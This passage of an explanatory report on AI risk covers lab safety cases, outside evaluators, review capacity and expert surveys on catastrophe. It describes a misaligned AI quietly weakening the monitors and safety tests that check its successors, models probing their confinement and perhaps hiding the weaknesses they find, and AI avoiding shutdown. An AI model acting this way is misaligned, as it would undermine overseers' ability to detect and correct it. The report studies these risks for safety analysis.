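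The tests of the model's abilities also overlapped. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked much the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a settings file to finish its task. The reviewers add that safety-critical industries often require failure rates of around one in a billion. Showing a rate that low by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take about three billion independent trials without a failure.

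A safety case can also go out of date before anyone finishes checking it. DeepMind expected its argument to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, and the review took three. Meanwhile, the company was trying to improve planning and awareness, which make a model more useful but weaken an argument that it lacks dangerous abilities.

The reviewers don't claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have caused severe harm. They set out to find reasons to reject the case, had little contact with DeepMind, and couldn't tell whether the company had used it to make decisions or published it only as research. DeepMind had already listed several of these weaknesses. Even so, the review shows that outsiders can find large gaps in a developer's argument without access to the model.

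### Checks that AI helps to build

DeepMind treats oversight as separate from the model in its argument, but the reviewers point out that Google uses Gemini to write and review code. If some of that code goes into monitoring tools and safety tests, a misaligned model could weaken the checks on its successors. It might make a scanner skip certain files, or slightly lower the passing score for a safety test. Each change would look minor, and the harm might come only months later, when a more capable model exploited the weakened checks.

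Suppose a set of tests catches 90 percent of serious faults, and each new generation of AI lowers that share by three percentage points. After five generations, the tests miss 25 percent of serious faults, up from 10 percent. Developers who use the weakened tests to compare new models with old ones may not see any decline.

The reviewers think deliberate sabotage of this kind has low to moderate plausibility, but that it is becoming more plausible. They consider a milder version highly plausible unless companies actively prevent it. In that version, which doesn't require misalignment, people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice when something is wrong. Using a separate AI to inspect the tests would help only if people had an independent reason to trust it.

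### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to complete structured safety documentation, known as safety cases, before continuing any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. Safety cases usually support a decision to deploy a system, but the attack on Hugging Face had begun during testing. OpenAI admits that a safety case for AI can't yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft, because new behaviour emerges with each gain in capability.

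*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's training safety guidelines in more detail. After the training team writes its safety case, another staff member writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time. If someone finds a new problem that might undermine the safety case, OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected training. After a serious incident, the company would publish what it had learned.

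Some of these rules address weaknesses that Barrett and colleagues found. The dissenting report is a kind of counter-case, and the pause allows for the possibility that a safety case stops being valid. But the writers, the dissenter and the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI.

OpenAI had already tightened its response to alerts in August. Staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In July, responders had taken about five and a half hours to begin stopping the agents. The new monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

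By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and had stopped giving models live internet access during advanced training. It said it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relied heavily on confinement. It tests that confinement by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. The models may find weaknesses that people would miss, but a misaligned model might not report what it finds.

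### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The news agency ANI reported that month that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first measure, promising evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match the promise.

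OpenAI signed its first agreements in November, with four organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes what each will do.

| Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests and monitors missed |
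| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models during training |

METR's and Transluce's work is directly relevant to Anthropic's second hypothesis. If outside reviewers find serious faults in models that passed every test, developers will know that passing those tests is weaker evidence of safety than they thought.

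The agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages, can speak only to certain staff, and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo has six people working on its evaluation for four months. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The three dismissed researchers argue that these conditions make it easy to hide problems. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says it has to balance access against security and confidentiality.

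### What slowing down would change

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment is improving, but not enough to match the higher stakes of more capable systems. If so, developers could improve alignment faster or slow capability growth. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman explained OpenAI's August pause in similar terms, saying the company had promised to step in when capability began to outpace its ability to ensure safety.

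The earlier review model shows how much a slowdown might help. In that model, people begin by reviewing all of an AI system's work, and their capacity for review doubles every year.

| AI output doubles every | Share reviewed after one year | Share reviewed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 2% |
| 6 months | 50% | 13% |
| 8 months | 71% | 35% |
| 12 months | 100% | 100% |

If AI output doubled every six months instead of every four, the share of it that people review after three years would rise from 2 to 13 percent. Companies could get the same result without slowing AI if they doubled review capacity every six months instead of every twelve. Either way, AI output would double one more time each year than review capacity, and that difference determines how quickly people fall behind.

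A brief pause helps much less unless people use it to improve their checks. If AI output stopped growing for two weeks while review capacity grew at its usual rate, the gain would disappear about a week after growth resumed. If a company used the two weeks to double its review capacity, the gain would last about six months.

One objection to slowing AI is that it also slows the tools people use to check AI. If Leike's AI researchers are the best hope for aligning later systems, a delay postpones their help. A slowdown helps people keep up only if some error correction doesn't depend on more capable AI. Training reviewers, securing computer networks and studying existing models would continue during a slowdown.

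Competition is a more immediate obstacle, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. The Trump administration and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, oppose a general slowdown. thezvi suggested in September that Anthropic could wait without falling behind because its best model was ahead, but a company can do this only while it leads. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027.

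Extra time also helps only if people use it. Greenblatt told Transformer that companies had put less work into supervising stronger models than he had hoped. He has written that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent, a personal estimate that assumes international coordination and heavy investment in safety, which is much more than a delay.

OpenAI has since proposed rules for the whole industry, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary published on 1 December. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models reached an agreed level of capability, starting with a check on monitorability. Further progress would then depend on error correction keeping up, however long that took. OpenAI left open where the first threshold should be and what a company would have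 to show to pass it. It suggested measuring progress partly by how well models predict text, which is easy to compare between companies but doesn't show when a model becomes dangerous.

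## What surveys of experts show

Surveys can show which steps specialists accept, and which they dispute, in the argument that more capable AI could lead to catastrophe. Their answers don't establish whether any step is correct, because nobody has seen an AI catastrophe and respondents are mostly judging the same incomplete evidence as everyone else.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

In August 2020, three researchers asked people who worked on AI risk how they thought an AI catastrophe would happen. For Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), they contacted 135 researchers at leading safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied, a response rate of 56 percent. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. Two were war and deliberate misuse of AI. The other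 three involved misaligned systems:

- A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- Many AI systems learn to seek influence and eventually fail catastrophically, as in the second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some of their influence, as in the first part.

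The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent. The averages for the five were between 15 and 18 percent. Respondents therefore gave the two gradual scenarios together roughly twice the probability of the sudden one.

Individual answers varied widely. For the sudden scenario, the middle half of answers ranged from 5 to 20 percent, and every scenario had at least one answer of 70 percent or more. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as certain as about the odds of a fair die).

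Sixty-nine percent had lowered their estimate for the sudden scenario since their first year in the field. This fits Adamczewski's account of how the arguments shifted, but some may have lowered it because they came to think another kind of catastrophe would happen first.

Respondents had to assume a catastrophe, so their answers don't show how likely they thought one was. The definition also included disasters that better use of AI could have prevented, such as a nuclear war that an aligned AI would have stopped. Clarke and his colleagues agreed that they should have made this clearer, and they advised readers to treat the results with caution.

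### AI that improves AI

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025, about the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see more of the relevant evidence, but they work for firms that are trying to create this loop, so it's hard to say which group to trust more.

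The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26 percent said that AI could already help build a better version of itself that would then continue the process with little human input. Another 21 percent expected this within two years, and 35 percent expected it in three to 25 years. Cunningham and colleagues had concluded that this self-improvement loop wasn't yet self-sustaining, so some of the 26 percent may have meant a weaker kind of feedback.

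About 52 percent also thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. That agrees with part of Byrnes's argument, but someone can expect a breakthrough without expecting a jump. Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 respondents at random, a result of 26 percent would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

No survey appears to have asked directly whether a survivable warning would come before a catastrophe. In the interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, early failures that could serve as warnings may happen where only the developer can notice them, as most of OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face.

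### Trying to change each other's minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. AI experts gave much higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting skills, and neither group persuaded the other. To find out why, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

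The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields. The project's funder and others in the effective altruism community had recommended them. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so their answers don't show how common either view is.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the other side's arguments. Both groups could summarise the opposing case well, so misunderstanding explains little of their disagreement.

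Participants then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates and would mostly be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5 percent.

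The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The most useful questions for the worried group were about alignment and alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities mattered little to either group.

Rosenberg and colleagues use two hypothetical participants to show how informative the better questions were. Each considers a different question and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the answer will be yes.

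| | Estimate of catastrophe now | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

If both answers are yes, the gap shrinks from 24 points to about 3. If both are no, which is more likely, it grows to about 29. If the two people accept each other's odds and neither would change their forecast because of the other's question, the gap averaged over the possible answers is still 24 points. An event can be expected to narrow the gap between two people only if they disagree about how likely the event is. This helps explain why even a good crux closed so little of the gap.

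The groups' longer-term disagreements correspond closely to the steps of the argument.

| Step | What the groups disagreed about |
|---|---|
| 1. Capability | How soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field |
| 2. Faults | How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction |
| 3. Correction | How well society will respond to the dangers |
| 4 and 5. Power and permanence | Whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for an advanced AI |

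Both groups agreed on a weaker version of step 1, giving about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at the mental part of more than 95 percent of economically relevant work. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group pointed out that large animals on most continents died out after humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

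### Have the cruxes come true?

Most of the institute's questions will not have final answers until 2030. The attack on Hugging Face is the closest evidence so far to what the sceptics wanted. But OpenAI was able to shut down the main model involved, so the attack does not show that an AI can copy itself, support itself and resist shutdown. The institute would have to ask the sceptics again to learn whether the attack changed their minds.

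Another strong crux for both groups was whether people they respect would change their minds. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), many specialists who were already worried became much more worried in the autumn of 2026, and some former sceptics partly changed their views. Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Christiano, who has joined OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. Even in the AI safety community, most people think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away.

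The most influential new evidence was a report METR published on 5 November. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important data before publication, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders who became more worried because of the report were therefore relying heavily on METR's judgement. Ten of them changing their minds is much weaker evidence than ten independent investigations.

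### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of AI capability are easier to check. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts from the institute's standing panel of experts, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, they predicted the length of software task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

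| Group | Record by the end of 2026 | Year when AI reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The median expert predicted that the record would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling about every seven months. If it doubled every 4.2 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimates, it would reach 6 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by about February 2027. The median expert was therefore predicting a marked slowdown. METR added a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its results on 8 May, so people who answered earlier were using a record that would soon be out of date.

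In another 2026 report, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to distrust the panel's later dates for step 1, but it is weak evidence about its members' judgement of the other steps. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term progress and still disagreed about extinction. If either group turned out to be right about 2030, it would deserve some extra trust, but not necessarily on an event that might happen decades later.

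The way the institute asks a question can also make the answer easy to misread. In one survey, the panel considered a scenario of "rapid" AI progress, and the institute first reported the result as the probability of that scenario. It corrected the wording after readers complained, according to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. This is a forecast of other experts' opinions, so someone certain that progress will be slow could still answer 23 percent if they expected that many colleagues to disagree.

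### What counts as a catastrophe

The most widely quoted estimates come from AI Impacts, which since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at top AI venues. Its latest report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, about 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because they now publish less.

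AI Impacts asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in October 2023, while the average rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Opinion shifted less than the doubled median suggests. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more, so if two in every hundred had answered 5 percent instead of 10, the median would have been below 10.

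The answers cover every route to the outcome, over any length of time. A researcher who fears a sudden takeover and one who fears gradual disempowerment could both answer 10 percent while disagreeing about almost every step along the way. On another question, 46 percent of respondents said that a powerful AI with badly set goals warranted substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83 percent for AI making false information easier to spread.

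Wording also has a large effect on the dates researchers give. They expected a 50% chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they didn't expect a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation until 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so one would expect the dates to be close, and AI Impacts isn't sure why they are 56 years apart. Estimates of how long people have to prepare could therefore differ by decades depending on which question they use.

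Other researchers have defined catastrophe very differently. In late 2025, MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the definition of catastrophe. In November 2026, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and other experts, which Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises.

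| Survey | What counts as a catastrophe | By when | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years | 2100 | Medians 0.12% and 20% |
| MIT groups, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
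| Svenska Dagbladet, 2026 | Extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future | 2050 | From low to 60–80% |

An event could meet the MIT groups' definition and be over within a year, so their high figures are not evidence about step 5. Rosenberg and colleagues' definition is much stricter and leaves out permanent disempowerment. Greenblatt, replying to the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, said the focus on extinction confused him because he thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

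Survey results also depend on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, audience members answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey. Their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. People who reply to a survey about AI risk may be as well, though AI Impacts found in 2023 that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates.

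In the Nordic survey, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Other respondents called it low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said people know far too little to estimate it. An average would leave out this third group, who may have been the best judges of the evidence.
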